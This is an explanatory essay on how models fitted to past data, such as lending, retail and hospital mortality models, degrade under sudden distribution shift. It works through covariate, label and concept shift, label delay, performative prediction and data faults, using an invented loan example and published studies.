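# Learned decision models under sudden distribution shift, and when people should override them

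## How a model trained on past data comes to make decisions

*Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) describes how people changed what they bought online within days in the spring of 2020, disrupting models that companies used to manage stock and screen payments for fraud. In less than a week, face masks, hand sanitizer and similar goods replaced phone cases and Lego among Amazon's ten most frequent searches. Companies had fitted their models to the old habits, and some had to correct the output by hand.

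A *learned decision model* is fitted to past data, and a fixed rule turns its output into an action or a recommendation. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to select patients for closer attention. The problem in 2020 was a *distribution shift*, in which the data the models were used on differed from their training data. Following a model from the old records to the decision helps show why a shift does damage and why the damage can go unnoticed for a long time.

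### From old records to an action

A decision model learns from a table of past cases. Each row holds the *inputs*, which are the facts available at the moment of decision, and a *label*, which is the outcome that became known later. In consumer lending, the inputs come from the application form, a credit bureau and, for existing customers, the lender's own files, according to *Comment* (Gayler, 2006), a credit-scoring practitioner's reply to a paper by the statistician David Hand. The label is whether the borrower defaulted, which depends on how the lender defines default. Lenders commonly count a customer as in default after three months of arrears, but Hand (2006) remarks in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that four months might work better if economic conditions changed.

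Fitting a model means searching a family of formulas for the one whose predictions are closest, on average, to the recorded labels. For a new case, the fitted formula returns a predicted probability, such as a 7% chance of default. The formula uses only correlations between the inputs and the labels. Gayler points out that the inputs on an application do not cause the default, and that default also depends on things that happen after the loan is granted, such as how the lender handles the account and the state of the economy. The economy of the training years affects every probability the model returns, because it helped determine how many of the borrowers in the training data defaulted.

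To turn a predicted probability into a decision, the lender sets a *threshold*, approving applications that fall below it and declining those above it. Gayler explains that lenders like to keep the prediction and the threshold separate because they can then change how many applications they decline without fitting a new model. Moving the threshold lets them trade profit against volume of business.

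Businesses unrelated to credit make decisions through the same steps. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* describes a model at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company whose workers collect goods from other companies' shops. The model estimates the probability that a worker will find a given item in a given shop, and thresholds on that probability determine which items customers can order. A strict threshold hides some items that are on the shelf, while a lax one lets customers order some that never arrive. Sometimes a person makes the final decision, as at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, where algorithms recommend garments to thousands of human stylists who choose what to send. When sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter of 2020, the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms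 had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*).

A threshold works as intended only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is *calibrated* when about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 10% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. A model can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. If it doubled every applicant's risk, it would still rank them in the same order, but a 10% threshold would turn away everyone whose real risk was above 5%. Instacart's calibration got worse during the pandemic because stock levels changed faster than the model could follow, and the gap widened between the availability it predicted and what workers found in the shops. Raising or lowering the thresholds was a way to restore a tolerable balance while the models caught up.

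### A loan model with invented numbers

In this invented example, 80% of a lender's applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed. The default rate is 4% for salaried applicants and 12% for self-employed ones. The lender fitted a model to its earlier loans to both groups, with type of employment as the only input. The model therefore predicts a 4% default risk for every salaried applicant and 12% for every self-employed one, and it is calibrated on those earlier loans. The lender approves every applicant whose predicted risk is below 10%, so out of 1,000 applicants it approves the 800 who are salaried and rejects the 200 who are self-employed.

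| Group | Applicants | Predicted risk | Decision | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 4% | Approve | 32 | 768 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 12% | Refuse | 24 | 176 |

The lender turns away 176 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 24 who would not. That may look like a poor bargain, and whether it is one depends on the stakes. Let a repaid loan earn an amount g and let a default cost an amount l. A loan to someone with default probability p then brings in, on average,

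(1 − p)g − pl,

which is positive only if p is smaller than g/(g + l). A threshold of 10% suits a lender for whom one default wipes out the profit on nine good loans. With g = 1 and l = 9, the average salaried loan earns 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60, while the average self-employed loan would lose 0.20 (0.88 − 1.08). So the refusals make commercial sense, by a modest margin, for as long as the two default rates stay where they were. If the salaried rate climbed past 10%, the lender would lose money on its average loan, and the model would go on returning 4%.

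When conditions are stable, people have good reason to trust these models because statistical prediction has often matched or beaten expert judgement, although experts occasionally know a decisive fact that the model does not use. The practical gains can also be large. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that one big British bank used machine learning to cut false alarms in its money-laundering checks by 70%.

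### What a test on past data can and cannot check

Developers test a model before they use it, usually by setting aside a random part of the old records, fitting the model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the labels in the part set aside. This held-out test is good at exposing *overfitting*, where a model has picked up accidental patterns in the records used to fit it. It doesn't show how well the model will perform if the world changes.

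The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Write P for the distribution behind the training data, that is, the frequencies with which inputs X and outcomes Y occur together in it. Fitting looks for a function f that makes the average loss small,

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E_P is the average over cases drawn from P. The held-out records come from P as well, so the error on them is an estimate of R_P(f). What matters to the lender is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q, the distribution of the applicants still to come. If Q equals P, the test result carries over. This is the *same-distribution assumption*, and a million more records from P would do nothing to confirm it. Holding out the most recent months instead of a random sample helps somewhat, because it can reveal a change that is already under way. It cannot reveal one that starts next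 month.

Statisticians have long known this. Hand quotes the credit-scoring author Hoadley: "High performance on the test sample does not guarantee high performance on future samples." Hand suspects that the assumption of an unchanging distribution is wrong more often than it is right. Twenty years later, developers still ordinarily deploy models on that assumption, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

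Another weakness of the held-out test is that models with similar scores can behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models for medical images, health records, language and other fields. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They scored about equally well on held-out data, but their results diverged, sometimes widely, on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. This can happen when two inputs always rise and fall together in the old records. One model may rely on the first input and another on the second, with no difference in their scores until the inputs stop moving together. A good test result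 therefore does not show whether a shift will come, or which of two models with equal scores would cope better with it.

Hand tests the assumption on data from 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997, of whom 8.86% turned out to be bad customers. He built a rule on data from just before that period and did not update it. Its error rate rose over the years, and because the rule had stayed the same, the customers must have changed. That change was slow and happened in ordinary times. The organisation that runs a model can also cause a change. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Google's model for predicting flu outbreaks from search queries was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overestimating flu by a factor of two, partly because Google's changes to its product had altered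 how people searched.

During the pandemic, the same process took only weeks. Online grocery delivery had mostly served tech-savvy city dwellers. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) explains that a demand model fitted to their orders could not forecast the rise that followed, because part of it came from a different kind of customer. Fraud detection also suffered. Many fraud tools flag spending that departs from a customer's usual pattern, and in the crisis almost all spending did, so Visa warned of a jump in false positives (alarms over honest payments). *New behaviors derail old training* recounts that the fraud-detection firm Featurespace had to revise its models of customer behaviour because surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts, had become normal.

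A survey from August 2020 gives a better idea of how common the problem was than anecdotes like these, which come from firms with a story to tell. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) summarises the results. The survey covered 26 banks, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets, and about 35% of them reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their models. It did not measure how large the losses were. Some banks may also not have known yet that their models were doing worse, because a loan granted in March 2020 had had only five months to go bad.

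### The wait for the label

The time between a decision and the moment its true outcome is known is the *label delay*. Its length varies widely. A bank may learn of a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and of a default only months after the lending decision, as Leest and colleagues point out. Until the outcomes are known, nobody can compute the model's current error rate. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a company whose model predicted which customers would leave. The model did much worse on new customers brought in by a marketing campaign, and the company found out a few months later, when the departures had become visible.

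In lending, the delay also means that some of a model's data is already old when the model is first used. According to Gayler, it takes a year or more for a reasonable share of bad loans to become apparent. The lender must also gather enough applications, prepare the data, and fit and install the model, so the oldest records are commonly three years old by the time the model goes into use. It is then common to use the model for three years. Near the end of that period, it may be deciding on today's applicants based partly on the behavior of people who applied six years ago.

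A second experiment by Hand on the same bank's customers shows how much this matters. He fitted two models, a simple linear rule and a more flexible decision tree, to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and ran both on later customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, and the bank could not get an unbiased sample of good and bad customers until the full term had passed. By then it would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have lost its advantage at about the time the bank could first have used it.

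A model can be repaired quickly when its labels arrive quickly. Instacart's workers mark each item as found or not found while they shop. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of the accuracy of the company's availability model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, which alerted the engineers that they had to retrain it. They began training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%. A mortgage lender could not have made this kind of repair by June, because it takes much longer to learn whether borrowers will repay their loans.

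Some labels never arrive. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Hand notes that this problem is so widespread in consumer finance that it has its own name, *reject inference*. The invented lender has an extreme form of it, since its rule refuses every self-employed applicant. If their default rate fell from 12% to 6%, lending to them would become profitable, but the lender would never get the repayment records it needed to find out.

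## Kinds of distribution shift, and what makes one sudden

Many kinds of event can make Q, the distribution of the data a model is used on, differ from P, the distribution its training data came from. A lender may attract a new kind of customer, a recession may push up defaults, or a programmer may break the table that holds applicants' employment details. Statisticians classify shifts by which parts of the distribution change. The classification matters because one kind of shift can leave all of a model's decisions correct while another makes the model fail badly.

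### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The share of cases with a particular x and a particular y is p(x, y), and there are two ways to break it down:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

The bar means "given", so p(y|x) is the frequency of an outcome among cases with the same inputs. In the invented loan example, 32 of every 1,000 applicants are salaried people who would default. We can calculate this share from the inputs, since 80% of applicants are salaried and 4% of those would default (0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032). We can also calculate it from the outcomes, since 5.6% of applicants would default and 57.1% of those (32 of 56) are salaried (0.056 × 0.571 ≈ 0.032).

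*Covariate shift* changes p(x), the mix of inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. *Label shift* changes p(y), the frequency of each outcome, while p(x|y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same. *Concept shift*, or concept drift, changes p(y|x), so the same input now leads to a different outcome. Some definitions, such as the one in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), also require p(x) to stay fixed, while others leave that open. Terminology is inconsistent in general, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for label shift alone.

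The outcome-first breakdown suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms, so the result is close to label shift. Lending fits neither breakdown neatly, since application details and defaults do not cause each other.

### The loan model under each shift

Suppose an advertising campaign changes the lender's applicants from 80% salaried and 20% self-employed to half of each, with no change in how either group repays. This is covariate shift. The average default rate among applicants rises from 5.6% to 8% (0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12%), but the model's two predictions and every decision are still correct. The lender approves 500 out of 1,000 applicants instead of 800, but a better model wouldn't help.

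The rule still works because the model has the right default rate for both groups. González and colleagues point out that a model may fit poorly where training data were sparse, and a covariate shift can move many cases into such a region. If the lender had based its 12% on ten old loans, the campaign would have exposed any error in that estimate.

For label shift, suppose instead that the overall default rate doubles to 11.2%, while defaulters and repayers each keep their old make-up. Salaried people were 57.1% of defaulters and 81.4% of repayers (768 of 944). Of 1,000 new applicants, 112 would default, 64 of them salaried and 48 self-employed. The other 888 would repay, on average 722.4 of them salaried and 165.6 self-employed. Bayes' rule, which turns p(x|y) into p(y|x), then gives the new risk in each group:

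q(default | salaried) = 64 / (64 + 722.4) ≈ 8.1%

q(default | self-employed) = 48 / (48 + 165.6) ≈ 22.5%

A label shift changes p(y|x), even though the meaning of default stays the same. González and colleagues reject the assumption that p(y|x) stays fixed, and the loan figures show why. Both of the model's predictions are now about half the true risk. The decisions are still right, because the true salaried risk of 8.1% is below the 10% threshold and the other group's 22.5% is above it, but the average salaried loan earns 0.19 instead of 0.60. If the overall default rate rose above about 13.7%, the salaried rate would pass 10% and the lender should stop lending to either group.

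Label shift is comparatively easy to correct. It multiplies the odds of default, p/(1 − p), by the same factor in every group, about 2.13 in this example. A lender with a good estimate of the new overall default rate can therefore correct all its predictions without fitting a new model.

As an example of concept shift, suppose mass layoffs raise the default rate of salaried borrowers to 14%, while the self-employed stay at 12% and the mix of applicants stays at 80/20. The lender still approves 800 salaried applicants out of 1,000, but 112 of them default instead of 32, and the average loan now loses 0.40. The model also ranks the two groups in the wrong order, since the self-employed are now safer. At 12% they are still too risky to accept, so the lender should refuse everyone. The applications look the same as before, and the model still predicts default rates of 4% and 12% in the same proportions,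 so statistical alarms that compare only inputs or predictions with past ones would not go off.

| | Salaried share of applicants | Salaried default rate | Self-employed default rate | Overall default rate | Profit on average salaried loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 4% | 12% | 5.6% | 0.60 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Label shift | 78.6% | 8.1% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0.19 |
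| Concept shift | 80% | 14% | 12% | 13.6% | −0.40 |

### How far data can tell the kinds apart

In the label shift, defaults doubled but the salaried share of applicants fell only from 80% to 78.6%. Chance alone often produces a change of that size in a batch of 1,000. Even a lender who was sure the change was real could not tell from the applications which kind of shift had caused it. Under a covariate shift, the overall default rate would be 5.7% and salaried applicants would still default at 4%, whereas under a label shift the rates would be 11.2% and 8.1%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift under its assumptions, which include having no outcomes for the new cases.

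Covariate and label shift can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) examines a broader class that contains both, in which the ratio of new to old frequencies splits into one part that depends only on the inputs and one that depends only on the outcome:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = h(x) g(y).

Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form. In the loan example, the odds of default among the self-employed must therefore remain about 3.3 times the odds among the salaried, however many such shifts occur. After the layoffs, the ratio is about 0.84. Such shifts alone could not have caused this change, so the lender could recognise a concept shift once it had repayment records for both groups. To get those records, it would need to have lent to some self-employed applicants.

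The type of shift also depends on which inputs the model uses. Suppose that 90% of salaried applicants work in stable industries and default at 2%, while 10% work in unstable ones and default at 22%, which gives the earlier average of 4%. If the share in unstable industries rises to 60%, the average becomes 14%. This is the concept shift just described if the model's only input is whether someone is salaried. If industry were also an input, the same change would be a covariate shift, and the predictions would stay correct. Many apparent changes in how people behave may be changes in the distribution of a variable that nobody recorded.

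### What makes a shift sudden

A *sudden shift* is one that is complete before enough new outcomes have arrived to refit the model. Let d be the label delay and c the time needed to collect enough cases from after the change. A shift that takes a time T to run its course is then sudden if

T < d + c.

The old model stays in use for longer still, because the organisation also needs some time b to fit, check and install its replacement.

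Suppose the invented lender receives 1,000 applications a month, waits twelve months to learn whether a loan has gone bad, and wants about 100 post-layoff defaults before it refits the model. One month's 800 loans contain 112 defaults, so c is one month, and any change that is complete within thirteen months is sudden. If installation takes another two months, the first corrected model is ready after fifteen. Most of that time is label delay, which hiring more engineers would not shorten. A change in customers' habits spread over three months would be sudden for this lender but gradual for Instacart, which gets its labels within hours.

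When a shift is gradual, regular refitting can track it with a lag. If the salaried default rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, the lender's newest model would always underestimate it by roughly 1.5 points. The lender could tolerate that error at a default rate of 4%, but it would be serious at 9%.

Seasonal change can be as fast as a sudden shift, but it recurs. A model fitted to one summer's sales will predict poorly in its first winter. Developers can mostly prevent this by training on several years of records and giving the model the date as an input. They cannot prepare a model this way for an event that is absent from the records.

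When a shift is temporary, the main danger may come from refitting the model. Some shocks end within days, as in August 2007, when a number of hedge funds using trading models lost heavily before prices reversed. If the layoffs lasted only six months and salaried borrowers then returned to their old default rate, the lender's refitted model would arrive nine months after the shock had ended. It would predict a 14% risk for salaried applicants whose real risk was again 4%. The lender would refuse them all and, as with the self-employed, never get the records that would show the mistake.

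### When the model's own use changes behaviour

An organisation can also cause a shift itself, by acting on its own predictions. Economists ran into this problem long before machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers advised governments by fitting statistical models of the whole economy to past data and using them to simulate untried policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these simulations could in principle give no useful information about what the policies would do. The models' equations summarise decisions that households and firms base partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the equations. This argument became known as the *Lucas critique*.

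One of his examples is consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share k of the income they expect to last and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who fits a line to spending and current income will find the slope

k × V_lasting / (V_lasting + V_temporary),

where each V is the variance of that part of income. With k = 0.9 and equal variances, to choose some simple numbers, the slope is 0.45. If a new policy evens out temporary swings until their variance is a quarter of what it was, the slope becomes 0.72. No consumer's tastes have changed, and yet the same change in current income now goes with a larger change in spending. In the terms used here, the policy has caused a concept shift.

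Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters refitted their equations often, and when recent errors were all in the same direction, they corrected the next forecast by the average error. He argued that this success is no evidence that the models can predict the effects of untried policies. The same caution applies when a lender moves its threshold without refitting the model, because doing so assumes that applicants won't respond to the new threshold.

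If applicants learn that the lender refuses the self-employed, some self-employed applicants may well describe themselves as salaried. If half of the self-employed did so, the lender would approve 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the default rate among those recorded as salaried would rise from 4% to 4.9% (44 of 900). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) connects this kind of behaviour with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

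A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. They call predictions that influence their own target *performative*. An ordinary test averages a model's loss over a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead average it over D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ:

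PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is a case with its inputs and outcome. Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the cases on which one judges them.

The loan example shows what happens when an organisation keeps refitting such a model. Suppose the lender also sets interest rates by predicted risk, and the default rate among salaried borrowers is 3% plus a quarter of the predicted rate. A prediction of 4% then produces a default rate of 4%, so refitting on the new records returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*. Now suppose an outside shock raises the 3% to 6%. The old prediction of 4% now produces a default rate of 7%. The lender refits the model, predicts 7% and charges more, which raises the default rate to 7.75%. After the next refit it reaches 7.94%, and with further refits it approaches 8%. At fifteen months a round, three refits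 take almost four years.

Refitting settles down here because defaults respond only weakly to the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is how far the distribution moves for a given change in the parameters, γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the loan example the right-hand side is 1 and ε is 0.25. Without the condition, refitting may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, much as drivers might avoid every road that a forecast calls busy. Each refit then reverses the last one. Even a stable model need not be the best available, since another might lead to better outcomes and a lower loss.

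*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a broader guarantee for methods that update a model as each new case comes in. Such a method reaches stability if its total loss in excess of the best fixed model grows more slowly than the number of cases, regardless of how the distribution responds to the model. This guarantee is more useful to a website than to a lender who waits a year for each outcome. The original framework also does not cover outside shocks, because it assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution.

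### When a faulty data feed looks like a changed world

A model's recorded inputs can change even when the applicants have not. Software assembles these inputs from forms, databases and other companies' files, and any of these can fail without stopping the model, as happened with a risk score for child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Leest and colleagues, in their 2026 work on testing models under shift, therefore distinguish the true inputs X from the recorded inputs X*. A *population change* alters people's true inputs, p(x), or how outcomes depend on them, p(y|x), while a *data fault* alters how the true inputs are recorded, p(x*|x).

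One example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. If customers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match customers with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but no more customers leave than before. Many people with a recorded activity of zero are now devoted listeners, so customers with a zero are less likely to leave than they used to be. The fault looks like a concept shift in the recorded data, even though the relation between true activity and leaving has not changed.

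A similar fault could cause the lender's records to list 300 of the 800 salaried applicants as self-employed. The lender would then have 500 recorded applicants of each type, as in the covariate shift, but the overall default rate would still be 5.6%. It would refuse 500 applicants, as it rightly did after the advertising campaign, but 300 of them would be salaried people with a 4% risk whom it should have accepted.

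A population change may require retraining or recalibration, while a data fault requires repairing the table or the software. Retraining on faulty records can cause losses that continue after the repair. The 500 people recorded as self-employed have an average default rate of 7.2%, because 300 of them are really salaried. If the lender refitted the model on their repayment histories, the new model would assign a 7.2% risk to every applicant recorded as self-employed, and the lender would approve them all. Once an engineer repaired the feed, the lender would be approving people who really are self-employed, with a 12% risk of default and an average loss of 0.20 per loan. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) covers other responses, including returning to an earlier version of the model or limiting what the system may do.

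Papers do not always distinguish covariate shift from a change in p(y|x). Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift. If x is the true temperature, the mix-up does not change x. If x is the recorded number, a reading of 40 now means something different, so p(y|x) has generally changed along with p(x). Neither case meets the definition of covariate shift, and a correction designed for covariate shift would give wrong results.

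Leest and colleagues measured the error of two methods for estimating a customer-loss model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift and reweights old cases so that their inputs match the new mix. Optimal transport assumes that recorded values have moved while outcomes have stayed the same, as in a data fault. When customers' behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average and optimal transport by 0.41. When the records had failed to match, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. With both problems at once, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, both larger than the 0.06 error from assuming that the score had not changed.

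Their method treats the two causes separately. It takes old cases with known outcomes, reproduces the fault on them (for example, by blanking the same share of fields), and reweights them to match the new population using only inputs that the fault has not touched. Running the model on the altered cases gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the run without one of the faults shows how much repairing that fault would improve performance. Across several datasets, the method generally had smaller errors than methods that allowed for only one cause.

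The approach requires engineers to know which faults have occurred. The experiments used simulated faults and mostly assumed that engineers had this knowledge, but in practice the necessary information is often missing. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online shops. Teams in six of the sessions tracked summaries of their models' predictions. Teams in only two kept a map of how data flowed from one processing step to the next, which engineers need to trace a strange input to its source.

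Even a complete map would not show which fault to repair first. In a twelve-week illustration with five simulated faults, Leest and colleagues found that a failed match affecting a substantial share of customers did little harm to the predictions, while a change in how the system recorded payment methods did more. The method also missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week eight, which came as the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from one week to the next and was unrelated to the simulated faults. The outcomes that would have revealed the fall took 37 days to arrive.

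## How much a sudden shift harms decisions, and what training can do beforehand

A model's predictions can become much less accurate without causing any wrong decisions. The hypothetical lender considers only whether the predicted risk is above or below 10%, so an error does no harm if the prediction stays on the correct side of that threshold. The average size of the errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage from a sudden shift, which depends on where the true risks end up relative to the threshold.

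### Wrong predictions and wrong decisions

If t stands for the threshold g/(g + l), the earlier formula for the average profit on a loan, (1 − p)g − pl, becomes

(g + l)(t − p).

A lender that approves an applicant whose true risk p is above t loses (g + l)(p − t) compared with refusing. A lender that refuses an applicant whose true risk is below t loses (g + l)(t − p) compared with approving. A decision's *regret* is how much less it brings in than the best available decision would have. With g = 1 and l = 9, the regret of a wrong decision is ten times the difference between the true risk and 10%. A correct decision has no regret, even if the prediction behind it was inaccurate.

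The table applies this to 1,000 applicants under the shifts described earlier, including the fall in the self-employed default rate from 12% to 6%. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment), averaged over all applicants, including those the lender refuses.

| | Average squared error | Profit | Best possible profit | Regret |
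|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.052 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| Covariate shift (advertising campaign) | 0.072 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Label shift (defaults double) | 0.100 | 146 | 146 | 0 |
| Concept shift (layoffs) | 0.125 | −320 | 0 | 320 |
| Self-employed become safer | 0.043 | 480 | 560 | 80 |

The label shift nearly doubles the error but causes no regret. Profit drops from 480 to 146 because the applicants have become riskier, but no other rule based on type of employment would have earned more. In the last row, the error falls because fewer defaults make the outcomes easier to predict, but the lender gives up 80 in profit by refusing people it should accept.

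Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, draw the same distinction for plans that an organisation makes once and then keeps. One of their examples is a boundary between two police districts. If demand grows evenly across the city, officers have more work but the best boundary stays the same, whereas if demand moves to one corner, the old boundary is no longer the best.

### A bound on the error after a shift

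Learning theory offers an upper limit on a model's error after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is a yes-or-no rule from some class of rules, S is the old ("source") distribution, and T is the new ("target") one. The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of old and new cases that the rule gets wrong.

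The middle term measures how far the inputs have shifted in ways that matter to this class of rules. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is large when the old and new cases require different rules.

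To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most ½d higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

If a refusal in the loan example counts as a prediction of default, the lender's rule is wrong for 208 of the 1,000 original applicants, because it approves 32 who default and refuses 176 who would repay. The single input takes two values, so only four rules are possible, and approving everyone has the smallest total error.

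After the advertising campaign, ½d is 0.30 because the salaried share has fallen from 80% to 50%, and λ is 0.056 + 0.080 = 0.136. The bound is 0.644, and the true error is 0.46. After the layoffs, d is zero because the mix of applicants has not changed, and λ is 0.056 + 0.136 = 0.192. The bound is 0.400, and the true error is 0.288. The bound is much higher for the campaign, which made none of the lender's decisions wrong, than for the layoffs, which made the lender lose money on its average loan. This is partly because the bound weights all mistakes equally, although a default costs this lender nine times what a good loan earns.

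More fundamentally, nobody can calculate λ without outcomes from the new distribution. The lender can calculate the first two terms as soon as the new applications arrive, but the layoffs don't change those terms. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a model may not carry over even when the divergence is zero. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule works well on both distributions, but a sudden shift puts that assumption in doubt.

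The lender must also estimate d from samples, and the theorem adds an allowance for chance,

4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of applications from each period, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and V measures how flexible the class of rules is (2 in this example). With 1,000 applications from each period and δ = 0.05, the allowance alone is 0.74. Added to the other terms, it pushes the limit above 1 in every case, even with no shift at all, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. Getting the allowance below 0.1 would take about 83,000 applications from each period, or nearly seven years of new ones. The theorem is useful for seeing what a model's survival depends on. It will rarely certify that a particular model is still safe to use.

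### Why a model stays confident where it has no data

Ordinary training does not ensure that a model's predictions will be uncertain for unfamiliar cases. It minimises the average loss over recorded cases only, so the data do not constrain the fitted formula elsewhere, and the model's predictions there depend on the kind of formula the developers chose.

Suppose the lender adds income as an input and fits a logistic model, which multiplies the odds of default by a constant factor for each extra unit of income. In the lender's records, incomes run from 20,000 to 60,000, the default risk at 20,000 is 12%, and the odds halve with every additional 10,000. At 60,000 the predicted risk is just under 1%. For an applicant who earns 120,000, the same formula gives about 1 in 7,500, although the lender has never lent to anyone with an income that high. The prediction becomes more extreme the further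 the applicant's income is above the range in the records. A decision tree would instead give this applicant the same risk as the highest earners in the records, which is less extreme but no better supported by the data.

A predicted probability of 1% looks the same whether the model was trained on thousands of similar cases or none. D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can disagree widely on cases unlike their training data, so comparing several models gives some warning. But models trained on the same records can also all be wrong about the same case.

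### What happened to hospital models

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic allowed a direct test. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models of six types to predict which patients would die in hospital after surgery, based on what doctors knew before the operation. They trained the models on 102,666 cases from a German university hospital from 2014 to 2019, then tested them on 4,802 cases from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May, during the first wave.

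The main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. A second measure, the AUPR, is the share of flagged patients who die, averaged as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more of the deaths. It fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Guessing would have scored about 0.01, since about 1% of patients died in each period.

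The death rate held steady, so a rise in deaths can't explain the fall in AUROC. But the patients were somewhat older, and the share for whom doctors ordered blood in advance rose from 31% to 38%. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, which may have removed many of the easy cases. If so, the AUROC could have fallen even where the predicted risks were still right.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the data included only about 22 deaths (one per cent of 2,251). The significance tests compared many models on the same few patients, so they do not show how much the result depends on who those 22 were. Neither measure sets a threshold, so they cannot be used to work out how many decisions would have changed.

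In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied slower change using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on later patients up to 2017–2019. Sepsis prediction declined most, with AUROC falling by 0.090. To show what this means for patients, they gave an example of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, in which the model would miss one more case than clinicians would have expected from the original test. This decline took most of a decade, whereas the Munich-style loss of 0.05 took weeks, but the hospitals and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison.

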